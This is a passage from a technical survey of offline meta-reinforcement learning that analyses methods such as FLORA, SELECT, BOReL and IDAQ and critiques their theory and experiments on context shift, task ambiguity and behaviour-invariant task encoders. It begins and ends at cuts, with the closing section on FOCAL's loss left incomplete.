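FLORA, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues, looks for the source of overestimation inside the critic. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = φ(s, a, s′, z)ᵀW(z), where φ describes the transition and W says how much the task rewards each feature. The value of an action splits in the same way:

Q(s, a, z) = ψ(s, a, z)ᵀW(z),

where ψ, known as the successor features, is the expected discounted sum of future φ. The appeal is that tasks with the same physics but different goals can share ψ and differ only in W.

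However, ψ also learns by bootstrapping, from the target φ + γψ′(s′, a′, z), and a′ may again be missing from the data. Wang and colleagues call the resulting error feature overgeneralization. They compared two Meta-World problems. On Drawer-Close, which had good data, splitting the value sped up learning, and the policy came to outperform the behaviour policy. On Door-Close, which had more poor trajectories, the value error grew exponentially and the policy collapsed, even as its divergence from the behaviour policy became small. This fits the *BRAC+* result that staying close to the data does not guarantee sound values.

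FLORA trains two networks for ψ and treats disagreement between them as a sign of an unfamiliar action. For each feature, it replaces the bootstrapped value with the mean of the two estimates plus α times their spread, where α is between −1 and 0. If the networks output 12 and 6, the mean is 9 and the spread, by FLORA's formula, is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2. With α = −1, the target uses about 4.8 instead of 9. If both networks output 10, the target uses 10 for any α. Lowering a feature's estimate lowers Q only if the feature's reward weight is positive. This would hold if the weights were probabilities, as Wang and colleagues interpret them.

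The program chooses α by trial and error from a fixed set of values, and becomes more likely to choose a value again if the policy's return rose in the episode that used it. This step is hard to reconcile with offline training, because recorded data don't contain the returns of a policy that is still changing. If those returns come from running the policy in the simulator, FLORA gets online feedback that competing methods don't get.

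Wang and colleagues tested FLORA on eight Meta-World problems with six seeds. All methods received stored context, so the comparison excludes context shift. FLORA had the highest average success rate on all eight problems, but often by a small margin, such as 50.1% against 49.6% for UNICORN on Push, and 71.0% against 69.5% on Push-Wall. Its largest lead was on Plate-Slide-Back, with 73.3% against 61.8% for FOCAL, but the reported errors exceeded 30 percentage points for both. On Point-Robot, CSRO was slightly ahead, at −186 against −198. On a version where wind pushes the point, FLORA scored −23 and the next best method −252, though these averages come from only two test tasks.

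FLORA also has a new encoder, so these scores don't isolate the critic's effect. The ablations give better evidence of it. With neither the new encoder nor the correction, performance declined during training, and adding the correction prevented this. In the windy environment, the split critic also beat an ordinary critic and one that predicts a distribution of returns. The better critic did not make the encoder's input more familiar, however, and FLORA did worse when Wang and colleagues let it gather its own context than when it used stored context.

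### Imitating only the better actions

A penalty for leaving the data also pulls the policy towards the bad actions in the data. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state are +1, with a value of 10, and half are −1, with a value of 2. A squared penalty on the distance to the recorded actions pulls the policy towards their average, 0, which is not among them.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Policy Constraints and Proximal Context Collection*, switch the penalty off for such actions. Their method, SELECT, trains the policy to maximise

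λQ(s, π(s, z), z) − w(s, a, z)(π(s, z) − a)²,

averaged over recorded states and actions. The weight w is 1 if the recorded action has a positive advantage, Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z) > 0, and 0 otherwise. The factor λ divides a constant by the average size of Q, so that the balance between the two terms doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. In the example, V is about 6, so the penalty applies only to +1 and pulls the policy there.

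The weight relies on the values of recorded actions, which the critic can estimate best. But in a continuous state space, most states appear in the data only once. If the one action recorded in a state has a negative advantage, only what the network has learned from neighbouring states keeps the policy near the data. SELECT allows some policy shift in those states to avoid copying poor behaviour.

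Li, Liang and colleagues compared SELECT with five methods, including FOCAL and CSRO, on six test-beds with five seeds. SELECT had the highest average return on all six in the online test, with the clearest leads on Point-Robot, Walker with varied physics, and a humanoid that must run in a given direction. SELECT trains its encoder with CSRO's loss, so the encoder is unlikely to explain its lead over CSRO. But SELECT also adds noise to the agent's actions while gathering context, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this noise from that of the weighted penalty. Running SELECT with stored context would remove the effect of the noise and show what the penalty contributes.

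### When the encoder changes during training

Even with stored context and no unsupported actions, training can go wrong because the policy learns from a representation that keeps changing. Training usually alternates between one encoder update and one policy update. After each encoder update, the same context gives a new z, but the policy has learned to act on the old one.

Suppose z = 1 stands for running left and z = −1 for running right. FOCAL's loss depends only on distances between representations, so an encoder update that swapped the two signs would leave the loss unchanged. The policy would then run the wrong way in both tasks until it relearned what z means. Real updates are much smaller than in this extreme case, but the policy still has to adapt to them.

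Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, call this task representation shift. They ask when one round of updates is certain to improve the return. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be the encoder's output before and after its update, Z* the output of an ideal encoder, and θ₁ and θ₂ the policy's weights before and after. J(Z, θ) is the expected return with a given encoder and policy. They assume that rewards are at most R_max and that a change in z changes the action probabilities by at most L times as much. Then

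J(Z₂, θ₂) − J(Z₁, θ₁) ≥ Δ − C · E[2|Z₂ − Z*| + |Z₂ − Z₁|],

with C = 2R_max L/(1 − γ)². Here Δ = J(Z*, θ₂) − J(Z*, θ₁) is the gain from the policy update as measured with the ideal encoder. If the right-hand side is at least zero, the round can't lower the return. Earlier analyses required only that the encoder be close to the ideal one. The new term, |Z₂ − Z₁|, is the distance the encoder has just moved.

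The proof changes either the encoder Z or the policy θ at each step, going from (Z₂, θ₂) to (Z*, θ₂), then to (Z*, θ₁), (Z₂, θ₁) and finally (Z₁, θ₁). Each encoder change adds at most C times the distance between the two encoders' outputs, and the policy change adds Δ.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is very strict. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and rewards of at most 1, moving z by 0.001 subtracts 20 from the guaranteed gain, when the highest possible discounted return is 100. Going directly from (Z*, θ₁) to (Z₁, θ₁) removes the separate movement term and gives the bound Δ − C · E[|Z₂ − Z*| + |Z₁ − Z*|], which is at least as tight by the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that movement itself does harm, and the evidence for that comes from the experiments.

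Zhang and colleagues derive from their condition that the encoder should wait until the policy has improved enough. Computing that point would require quantities that nobody knows during offline training, so they tested fixed schedules instead. The tests covered six task families and three ways of training the encoder, with BRAC for the policy, stored context and eight seeds. These are the average returns with FOCAL's contrastive loss:

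| Test-bed | 3 encoder updates per policy update | 2 per policy update | 1 per policy update (usual) | 1 per 2 policy updates | 1 per 3 policy updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Dir | 188 | 211 | 208 | 268 | 259 |
| Walker-Param | 302 | 333 | 299 | 450 | 433 |
| Push | 662 | 941 | 839 | 1,558 | 1,173 |
| Reach | 2,622 | 2,788 | 2,580 | 2,803 | 2,617 |
| Dial-Turn | 1,314 | 1,035 | 1,146 | 1,119 | 1,050 |
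| Button-Press | 1,573 | 1,168 | 1,207 | 645 | 1,296 |

Updating the encoder half as often raises the return by 29% on Ant-Dir and by 51% on Walker-Param, but nearly halves it on Button-Press, where updating the encoder more often works best. Zhang and colleagues had no way to choose the best schedule for a task without seeing the results.

Their significance tests compare each schedule with the worst one rather than the usual one, which makes the differences look more decisive than they are. A simple count is better evidence. The usual schedule never has the highest average in the 18 comparisons across six families and three encoder losses. If all five schedules were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of that would be 0.8¹⁸, or about 2%, so the schedule probably matters. It is less certain that it matters because z moves, since a slower schedule also trains the encoder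 less in total and may reduce overfitting.

On Ant-Dir, Zhang and colleagues also trained the encoder first and then froze it, which removes the movement. This did clearly worse than training the encoder and policy together. They attribute this to the frozen encoder keeping errors that further training could reduce. They also found that encoders with less distinct clusters sometimes gave higher returns. Plots of well-separated clusters, which many papers offer as evidence of a good encoder, are therefore a poor guide to how well the policy will perform.

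## What the offline data cannot reveal about a task

Even an agent with an ideal encoder and critic can fail in a new task, because its datasets may lack the information that distinguishes the training tasks or may misrepresent how often an action is rewarded.

### Two tasks that look like one

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Dorfman, Shenfeld and Tamar, 2021) describes two navigation tasks. The reward is in a blue circle in task A and a yellow circle in task B. The behaviour policy for each task goes to the rewarded circle and never visits the other.

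| | Blue circle pays | Yellow circle pays |
|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 0 |
| Task B | 0 | 1 |
| Dataset from A | 1 | no data |
| Dataset from B | no data | 1 |
| One task with both rewards | 1 | 1 |

The task in the last row could have produced both datasets if one policy went to the blue circle and another to the yellow. More data from the same policies would not show whether the datasets came from one task or two. Dorfman and colleagues call this MDP ambiguity. The data for tasks i and j are ambiguous if there is a single task M and two policies, π and π′, such that running π in M gives the same distribution of transitions as the dataset for i, and running π′ in M gives the same distribution as the dataset for j. Otherwise the data are identifiable.

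Labelling the datasets doesn't help much. FOCAL's encoder learns that the two datasets come from different tasks, but no transition shows that the yellow circle gives no reward in A. Under context shift, an encoder ignores rewards it could have used. Here the datasets differ only in behaviour, so the encoder can only learn to tell the tasks apart by behaviour. Dorfman and colleagues trained an agent, without correcting for ambiguity, to find a hidden goal on a semicircle. The agent inferred that the goal was at the first point it visited on the arc.

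Two tasks, A and B, are identifiable if their datasets share at least one state and action whose outcome differs between the tasks. No single task M could then match both datasets, because it would have to give two different outcomes for the same action in the same state. If M can be any conceivable task, the condition is also necessary. When the datasets agree wherever they overlap, we can build M by copying A's outcomes where A has data and B's outcomes elsewhere. Knowing that each task rewards only one circle rules out this M and removes the ambiguity, but a neural network lacks this constraint unless someone builds it in.

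Dorfman and colleagues expect ambiguity when tasks differ in only a few places, as with sparse rewards or a peg-insertion problem where the hole moves. They don't expect it in Half-Cheetah-Vel, where rewards are dense. But dense rewards don't rule out ambiguity. If every behaviour policy in Point-Robot moved the robot straight from the centre to a different goal, no two datasets would share a state and action, and the data would be ambiguous. Complete training logs make this less likely because the robot wanders in early attempts.

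### Filling in the missing outcomes

Dorfman and colleagues propose a different way to collect the data, called policy replaying. For each training task, the experimenter repeatedly picks a behaviour policy at random from those of all the tasks and records a trajectory with it. The data for task A then include trajectories in which task B's policy enters the yellow circle and receives a reward of zero.

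The resulting data are identifiable if each task's own policy reaches, for every other task, some state-action pair whose outcome differs between the two. *Offline Meta Learning of Exploration* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, proves this for tasks with different physics too. In that case, task A's policy may never reach the distinguishing state when it runs in task B. But both runs use the same policy and start from the same distribution of states, so they can diverge only if some state-action pair they share has different outcomes in the two tasks, and that pair identifies the task.

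Replaying requires access to the environments, which an offline learner doesn't have. Reward relabelling produces equivalent data by calculation when the tasks differ only in their rewards. The program takes a trajectory from task i, keeps its states and actions, and replaces each reward with the one task j would have given:

r̂ₜ₊₁ = Rⱼ(sₜ, aₜ).

It then adds the trajectory to the data for j. Because both tasks have the same transitions, i's policy could have produced exactly this trajectory in j.

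The calculation needs Rⱼ in places where j's dataset has no entries, so someone must supply the reward function. A reward model fitted to A's data would have to guess the reward at the yellow circle. Dorfman and colleagues consider this requirement mild, since practitioners usually specify the reward themselves. That is reasonable for a simulated robot, and in one of their experiments they collected data with a dense reward and later replaced it with a sparse one. But if the reward is a patient's recovery, no formula gives the result of a treatment the patient did not receive. Relabelling also fails when the tasks differ in their physics, because the next state would change as well as the reward.

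Their method, BOReL, combines these remedies with a learned belief about the task. In their experiments, the remedies helped greatly when tasks differed in a few places and made little difference otherwise, as the theory predicts. When BOReL relabels a trajectory, it picks the new task at random. *Hindsight Foresight Relabeling for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports better results from choosing the task by its expected usefulness, but this was in online training, where relabelling shares data between tasks rather than resolving ambiguity.

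### When the expert's choice predicts the reward

*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a different problem, transition-reward shift. Its example has v tasks, v actions and a single state, and each episode lasts one step. Action i gives a reward of 1 in task i and 0 in all the others. The behaviour policy for task i is an expert that always takes action i.

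Every recorded reward is therefore 1, so in the offline data each action seems certain to be rewarded. Online, the agent doesn't know which task it is in, so its first action is rewarded with probability 1/v.

Within any one task, an action still has the same outcome online as offline. The difference appears when we pool the tasks. For the first action, the offline and online probabilities of an outcome are

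offline: Σᵢ P(i) βᵢ(a|s) pᵢ(r, s′|s, a) / Σᵢ P(i) βᵢ(a|s)

online: Σᵢ P(i) pᵢ(r, s′|s, a).

An average over the offline data gives more weight to tasks where the behaviour policy chose the action more often. An expert tends to choose an action in tasks where it works, so the recorded outcomes are better than an agent new to the task should expect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues define transition-reward shift as a difference between the offline and online probabilities of the next state and reward, for some action and some history that the agent can reach online. They consider only agents that choose recorded actions, so this shift is separate from policy shift.

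Suppose v = 5 and the agent has five episodes. Offline evaluation promises a total reward of 5. The best online strategy is to try a new action each time until one pays, and then to repeat it. The paying action is equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth in the agent's order. The totals in these cases are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which average 3. No strategy can do better, because by episode k the agent has tried at most k different actions, so its chance of a reward in that episode is at most k/5. These chances sum to

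1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5 + 4/5 + 5/5 = 3.

For any v, with v episodes, the best average is (v + 1)/2, and offline evaluation overstates it by (v − 1)/2.

An agent trained on these data may not even find the best strategy, because the data contain no failures. After action 2 fails, the agent should conclude that it is in one of the other four tasks, but it never encounters that state of knowledge in training. An agent that repeats its first choice earns 1 on average.

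Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse nearly the same example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. They build a probability model from the choices of an expert who knows where the prize is. If the model then picks a box itself and treats the choice as though the expert had made it, it predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked. The correct probability is 1/2. The hidden task is a confounder, meaning that it influences both the expert's action and the outcome. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the model's own action as an intervention, which carries no evidence about the task:

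P(i | do(a), o) ∝ P(i) · pᵢ(o|a),

where o is the outcome and "do" marks an action the model chose itself. Treating the action as the expert's would add the factor βᵢ(a), which is the policy term from the log-odds calculation.

### Learning only from familiar episodes

Wang, Zhang and colleagues keep that factor. In their theory, the agent holds a joint belief about the task and the behaviour policy. After each step it multiplies the probability of each pair (i, β) by

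β(a|s) · pᵢ(r, s′|s, a).

If an episode is impossible under every pair, the agent can't update its belief on it and discards it. In the five-action example, every failed episode is impossible under every pair, because an expert never plays an unrewarded action. The agent therefore keeps guessing until an action earns a reward, and only then updates its belief.

They prove that an agent restricted to feasible updates stays within the histories that the data cover. Online outcomes then match the recorded ones, and offline evaluation converges to the online result as the dataset grows. This result motivates their algorithm, IDAQ, which uses an episode's return to estimate whether the episode resembles the offline data.

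In the example, the guarantee holds only for the episodes the agent keeps. Each of those gives the guaranteed reward of 1, but the discarded attempts use up episodes too. The agent also forgets which actions failed, so it may try them again. Its chance of having found the rewarded action by episode k is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, and these chances sum to about 2.3 over five episodes.

| Five actions, five episodes | Average total reward |
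|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | 5 |
| Agent that remembers failures | 3 |
| Agent that discards failures and guesses again | 2.3 |
| Agent that repeats its first choice | 1 |

Discarding failures is still sensible if the trained networks would misread them, but it has a price.

The theorem also requires misleading episodes to be impossible, not just rare. Suppose the task's own expert collects half of the episodes in each task, and experts drawn at random from all five collect the rest. Action 2 then makes up 60% of the data in task 2 and 10% in each of the other four tasks. Across all five tasks, 60% of the recorded plays of action 2 are rewarded, but its first play online is rewarded 20% of the time. Failures now appear in the data, so the agent discards nothing and the mismatch remains.

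The published proof does not account for this case because its formula for offline outcomes omits βᵢ(a|s). Without that factor, the formula gives 1/v offline in the original example as well, so the shift that the theorem is meant to correct would not exist. If the factor is restored, the example shows the shift again, but the general claim that outcomes match no longer holds.

Noisy outcomes make the problem worse because they can make the belief itself wrong. In the earlier example of five left moves, every step was possible under both tasks, but a belief that included the policy term favoured the wrong task by 243 to 1, and the filter would have kept all five moves.

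The agent must also be able to produce familiar episodes. A further theorem shows that, given enough training tasks and datasets, some guess about the task will lead to a familiar episode with high probability. The proof relies on a training task close to the new one, and its bound on the distance between them shrinks extremely slowly as training tasks are added. For one state, five actions and two possible rewards, it would take about 10²⁰ training tasks to guarantee with 95% probability that one of them has every outcome probability within 0.1 of the new task's. The example itself has only five tasks, so the bound is far too pessimistic there, and it gives no practical estimate of how many tasks are enough.

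### Separate problems with a common source

Wang, Zhang and colleagues call MDP ambiguity and transition-reward shift "orthogonal", meaning that either can occur without the other. Ambiguity concerns whether the training tasks can be told apart from the data, while the shift concerns whether recorded outcomes match those the agent will meet. In the mixed dataset above, the tasks can be identified because every action appears in every task, but the recorded outcomes are still too favourable. If one policy collects the data in both navigation tasks and visits neither circle, there is no transition-reward shift, but the two datasets are identical and therefore ambiguous. The original five-action data have both problems, since a single task in which every action is rewarded would explain all the data.

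Wang, Zhang and colleagues rely on existing methods such as FOCAL to deal with ambiguity during training. This is optimistic, because FOCAL can't supply an outcome that is missing from both datasets.

Transition-reward shift disappears if one adaptive policy collects the data in all tasks, choosing each action based on its history without being told the task. The probability of an action given the history is then the same in every task, so it cancels from the offline formula. Policy shift remains because the adaptive policy may never take some actions. Ambiguity disappears only if the policy visits the states that distinguish the tasks.

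The cancellation requires the encoder to see the full history. In the five-action example, an adaptive collector that follows the best strategy repeats the rewarded action once it has found it. On average, 60% of its recorded actions are rewarded, compared with only 20% of first attempts. An encoder that reads a random batch of these transitions, without the earlier failures, can again infer the task from the actions alone. Replaying all the experts equally often avoids this, because their choices don't depend on earlier outcomes.

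| Who collects the data | MDP ambiguity | Transition-reward shift | Policy shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own expert | Likely if tasks differ in few places | Likely | Possible |
| All experts, equally often in every task | None, if each expert's own data include telling outcomes | None | Possible |
| One adaptive policy | None, if it visits telling states | None, given the full history | Possible |

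### The price of wider data

Wider data can help even when the tasks are identifiable. Dorfman and colleagues varied the starting positions in the data for a four-legged robot seeking a goal on a semicircle. BOReL's average return was 171.8 with starts spread over a large region, 102.8 when they excluded starts on the semicircle, and 99.2 with a single starting point. BOReL includes relabelling, so ambiguity about the task is unlikely to explain the gap. Adding a conservative critic raised the single-start return only to 112.4, so handling unrecorded actions better did not make up for the missing data.

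With a fixed budget, however, more varied data contains fewer good examples. The Meta-World datasets of Wang, Zhang and colleagues have 40 training tasks with 45 trajectories each. If all 40 experts contributed equally to each task's data, each task would have about one trajectory from its own expert, and a penalty for departing from the data would pull the policy towards the behaviour of the other 39. Dorfman and colleagues replaced only half of the episodes in their experiments, which keeps more expert data but, as in the mixed example, can leave part of the transition-reward shift in place.

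Replaying can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because it runs a controller on a machine it was not tuned for. Dorfman and colleagues compare their approach to randomised controlled trials in medicine, which also change how people collect data so that the data can answer the question. If doctors always give each kind of patient the treatment they think best, their records can't show how those patients would have done on another. To find out, the doctors would have to give some patients a treatment they would not otherwise have chosen for them.

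## What it means for a task representation to be independent of behaviour

Most work on context shift aims for an encoder whose output depends on the task that generated the data and not on which policy collected it. Yuan and Lu describe this as capturing rewards and transitions while "eliminating the information of the behavior policy". By their test, an agent with such an encoder should earn high returns whichever policy supplies the context. Later papers express the aim as formulas with differing requirements, and some of these formulas would allow a useless representation or penalise a perfect one.

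### Behaviour variables and outcome variables

Li and colleagues, who developed UNICORN, split each transition into behaviour variables, X_b = (s, a), and outcome variables, X_t = (r, s′). The policy chooses the action and influences which states the agent visits. Once the state and action are fixed, only the task determines the reward and next state.

Let M be the task, drawn at random from the training tasks, X = (X_b, X_t) the context and Z the representation. The information that Z carries about the context is

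I(Z; X) = H(Z) − H(Z|X_b, X_t)
 = [H(Z) − H(Z|X_b)] + [H(Z|X_b) − H(Z|X_b, X_t)]
 = I(Z; X_b) + I(Z; X_t|X_b).

The second line only subtracts and adds H(Z|X_b), so the identity holds for every encoder and dataset. I(Z; X_b) measures how much information z carries about the states and actions. I(Z; X_t|X_b) measures how much z adds about the outcomes once the states and actions are known. Li and colleagues call the first term the "lesser causality" and the second the "primary causality". Qian and colleagues use this split to define a representation as behaviour-invariant if it has a high I(Z; X_t|X_b) and a low I(Z; X_b).

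### Going left or right

A hypothetical example shows what such a definition can achieve. There are two equally likely tasks, left and right. A context is a single step with a direction and a reward. The reward is 1 if the direction matches the task and 0 otherwise.

Direction and reward together always identify the task, so every context contains 1 bit of information about it. If the behaviour policy goes the correct way with probability p, the direction alone provides 1 − H₂(p) bits, where H₂(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The reward provides the remaining H₂(p) bits.

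| Correct direction | Task information in direction | Added by reward | Most that z can hold if I(Z; X_b) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect expert, every recorded reward is 1, so the rewards carry no information about the task, and removing the direction from z leaves no task information in it. An encoder could learn that the task is the direction taken, or that it is the direction taken if rewarded and the opposite otherwise. Both rules give the same answer on every recorded context, but only the second works when an explorer goes the wrong way. The data contain no failures that would distinguish the two rules, and an invariance objective cannot add them.

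The last column shows that full invariance loses task information even when the data contain failures. With 100 contexts at 80%, 40 contexts in the left task go left and 10 go right, while in the right task 40 go right and 10 go left. For z to be independent of direction, each of its values must cover equal numbers of left-going and right-going contexts. A value that means "left task" can therefore include all 10 contexts that went right in the left task, but only 10 of the 40 that went left. The same limit applies to the right task. The other 60 contexts must share a value that reveals nothing about the task, so z identifies the task only 40% of the time and holds 0.4 bits.

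### Four candidate representations

The next table compares four possible versions of z in the same example, with the behaviour policy correct 80% of the time. All numbers are in bits.

| What z records | About direction | About reward, given direction | About the task | About direction, given the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The direction | 1 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
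| The reward | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| The correct task | 0.28 | 0.72 | 1 | 0 |

A z that records only the reward fits Qian and colleagues' definition perfectly. It contains as much information as possible about the outcome and none about the direction, since 80% of moves are rewarded in either direction. But this z is useless to the policy, because a reward without a direction doesn't identify the task. A z that records the correct task fits the definition less well because it contains 0.28 bits of information about the direction.

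Those 0.28 bits are unavoidable because a z that identifies the task must carry at least as much information about X_b as the task itself does, so I(Z; X_b) ≥ I(M; X_b). A representation can therefore be fully invariant and fully identify the task only when the recorded states and actions carry no information about the task.

### What the bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues connect the two parts of the context to the task with a theorem:

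I(Z; X_t|X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X_t|X_b) + I(Z; X_b),

which they prove "up to a constant". The upper bound needs only the assumption that the encoder learns about the task solely through the context. Processing a context cannot add information about the task, so Z can't carry more information about M than about X. All four rows of the table satisfy it.

The lower bound fails for the z that records the reward, since 0.72 is more than 0. The theorem survives only because of the constant. Its proof assumes a fixed dataset, so that every term without Z stays the same while the encoder trains, and it drops those terms. If we keep them, the result is

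I(Z; M) ≥ I(Z; X_t|X_b) − H(X_t|X_b).

The information z carries about the outcomes, I(Z; X_t|X_b), cannot exceed the uncertainty about them, H(X_t|X_b). The right-hand side is therefore never above zero, and the inequality only establishes that mutual information isn't negative. (This assumes finitely many possible outcomes, as the proof's use of entropy requires.) Dropping a constant doesn't change the gradients a program computes, but it does matter when we ask whether a high I(Z; X_t|X_b) guarantees that z identifies the task.

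The bound can be repaired by measuring z against a second transition X′, drawn separately from the same task. Z and X′ are then related only through M, so

I(Z; X′_t|X′_b) ≤ I(Z; X′) ≤ I(Z; M),

with no constant. In the example, knowing that one move earned a reward doesn't help to predict the reward for another move, so the useless z now scores 0. The correct task still scores 0.72. A sound objective therefore asks z to predict outcomes that the encoder has not seen.

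Li and colleagues use their theorem to rank earlier methods. They show that FOCAL's loss approximately maximises the upper bound and that the loss of CORRO, Yuan and Lu's method, approximately maximises the lower one, with CSRO between the two. They conclude that CORRO has a theoretical assurance that FOCAL lacks and is therefore more robust to context shift, but with the constants restored, neither method has that assurance. In experiments, Yuan and Lu found CORRO far more robust than FOCAL. When Li and colleagues supplied contexts from other tasks' policies, however, FOCAL had the higher average return on five of six test-beds, including 173 against 120 on Ant-Dir. The decomposition is useful for describing what an encoder stores, but it does not predict which method will work better.

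### Equal returns and independence

Gao and colleagues write J(π_θ, πₑ) for the expected return of the final policy π_θ when πₑ collects the context. Their proposition is that, in a given task, πₑ and the behaviour policy lead to the same expected return if and only if I(z; πₑ) = 0.

The "if" part is correct because the collector can affect the final episode only through z. If z has the same distribution whichever policy collected the context, the final policy behaves the same way and earns the same return on average.

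The "only if" part is false. Suppose the goal in Point-Robot is at 90 degrees on the arc. The encoder outputs a z for a goal at 60 degrees when its contexts come from one data-collection policy, and a z for 120 degrees when they come from another. The final policy misses the goal by about 0.52 in both cases, and the two paths are mirror images with equal returns, yet z identifies exactly which policy collected the data. The published proof gives no argument for its step from equal returns to equal distributions of z.

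If the returns are equal for every possible final policy, z must have the same distribution under both collectors. Otherwise some z values would be more common under one collector, and a final policy that acted well only on those values would earn more under that collector. No experiment tests every final policy, so matching scores in the offline and online tests are weak evidence of independence.

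Nor can a program measure I(z; πₑ) during training, since the exploration policy doesn't exist yet. Replacing it with the behaviour policy β creates another difficulty. If each task has one behaviour policy of its own, naming the policy also names the task, so across the training tasks

I(Z; β) = I(Z; M).

Any encoder that made z independent of β would also remove all information about the task. Gao and colleagues therefore use the state and action as a stand-in for the policy and penalise I(z; (s, a)). Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues instead maximise the uncertainty about the action once the state and z are known. The chain rule relates the two choices:

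I(Z; X_b) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; A|S),

where S is the state and A the action. Penalising the whole sum discourages z from recording where the agent went as well as what it did there. The entropy objective is aimed mainly at the second term, which leaves more room for information in the states.

### When states carry real information

That room matters when tasks differ in their physics. For example, a cart might weigh 1 kilogram in one task and 2 kilograms in another, while the same behaviour policy pushes it from rest with a force of 1 newton in both. After a second, the light cart moves at 1 metre per second and the heavy one at 0.5. This speed is the next state in the first transition, so it belongs to X_t. It is the current state in the second transition, so there it belongs to X_b and fully reveals the mass. Any z that identifies the mass then has an I(Z; X_b) of 1 bit, although the behaviour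 was the same in both tasks. Forcing I(Z; X_b) to zero would make the encoder discard the mass.

Li and colleagues acknowledge this exception, noting that the state also depends on M when tasks differ in their transitions or starting states. They treat this dependence as weak, but in the cart example it is complete.

The split works even less well for whole trajectories, which Qian and colleagues use as contexts. Every next state except the last is also the current state of the following step, so if X_b includes all the states, it already contains nearly all the next states. I(Z; X_t|X_b) then measures little besides the information in the rewards. In a family such as Hopper, where all tasks share one reward function, the rewards add little, so a representation could identify the physics perfectly and still score close to zero on the term that is meant to be primary.

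The information in a state can also mislead. An explorer that pushes the heavy cart with 2 newtons of force brings it to 1 metre per second, the speed the light cart reached in the training data. An encoder that infers the mass from the speed alone would mistake the heavy cart for the light one. The speed is reliable evidence of the mass only when combined with the push that produced it. Ma and colleagues' method, which drops the policy term from the log-odds, combines states and actions in this way. It looks for the z under which a model of the environment makes the observed outcomes most likely, given the states and actions. It therefore needs no penalty on what z reveals about the states.

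### A collector that finds nothing

Even an encoder that interprets outcomes correctly cannot make z independent of every collector. A Point-Robot agent that never leaves the start gathers the same context whichever goal is correct, so z has the same distribution in every task when this agent collects the context. If z were independent of the collector, every other collector would produce that distribution too, and z could not distinguish the tasks.

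The proof by Gao and colleagues requires z to have the same distribution "for any" exploration policy. Only a useless encoder could meet that requirement literally, because a good encoder should respond differently when a policy has found little evidence about the task, for example by producing a z that represents uncertainty. Independence is a reasonable goal only among policies that collect enough evidence to identify the task.

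In practice, the methods add a weighted penalty and do not force any of these quantities to zero. Gao and colleagues accept that their penalty cannot completely remove the policy's influence. A moderate penalty may still help by making the representation depend more on outcomes than on the shortcut. To test when it helps, Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues compared the benefit of their objective with how much the expert policies differed between tasks. Across their test-beds, the correlation was 0.75 for tasks within the training range (p = 0.058) and 0.69 for tasks outside it (p = 0.086). With so few test-beds this is only suggestive, but it fits the account of the shortcut. It also implies a trade-off, because actions usually reveal most about the task where expert policies differ most, so full invariance would discard the most task information there.

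### Independence within each task

A better criterion compares only contexts from the same task. It requires

I(Z; X_b|M) = 0,

so that z does not vary with the collector's states and actions once the task is fixed. In the table of candidates, the correct task meets this condition, while the direction and the reward both miss it by 0.72 bits. In the cart example, a z that records the mass also meets it, because the mass doesn't vary within a task. The criterion allows z to be related to behaviour across tasks, as long as the task itself accounts for the relation.

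A constant representation also meets the condition, so a definition must require a high I(Z; M) too. Together, the two requirements select the correct task from the four candidates. They describe behaviour invariance more accurately than a low I(Z; X_b) does, if each context contains enough evidence.

Neither version of independence is enough to find the rule that uses the reward when the data comes only from experts. If the policy always goes the correct way, the direction never varies within a task, and I(Z; X_b|M) is zero for every z. An encoder that reads only the direction then identifies the task and satisfies the conditional version, but it fails when an explorer goes the wrong way. On the same data, the condition I(Z; X_b) = 0 rules out every informative z, including one that uses the reward.

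Qian and colleagues use both versions. Their definition asks for a low I(Z; X_b), but their theorem bounds I(Z; X_b|M). It assumes that, within each task, the z inferred from any trajectory is close to a common distribution for that task, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most ε. Then I(Z; X_b|M) ≤ ε, and for any two collectors π and π′,

TV(p(Z|M, π), p(Z|M, π′)) ≤ √(2ε).

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of z values. If ε is 0.02, TV is at most 0.2. The bound reaches 1 at ε = 0.5, where it is uninformative because TV can never exceed 1.

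The derivation is sound, but its assumption covers every policy, including the exploration policy. Training can only make the representations more similar for trajectories in the dataset, so the theorem assumes what an encoder needs to show, that it is robust to new data-collection policies. Qian and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that the prediction loss of MetaSTAR's world model keeps ε small. That loss compares predicted and actual latent states of the environment, not representations of the task, and MetaSTAR stops reducing it once the divergence falls below 1. If ε were 1, the bound would be about 1.41, too large to guarantee anything.

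## Encoders trained to separate tasks and discard behaviour

FOCAL's loss dates from 2020 and is still part of most encoders of this kind, including MetaSTAR's in 2026. It trains z to differ between tasks but does not control what makes z differ. Later methods therefore add a term to the loss, or change the training data, so that the encoder can't rely on the behaviour policy.

### A loss on distances

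FOCAL compares pairs of contexts from the training datasets. For two representations zᵢ and zⱼ, the loss is

‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² if both contexts come from the same dataset,

b / (‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ⁿ + ε) if they come from different datasets.

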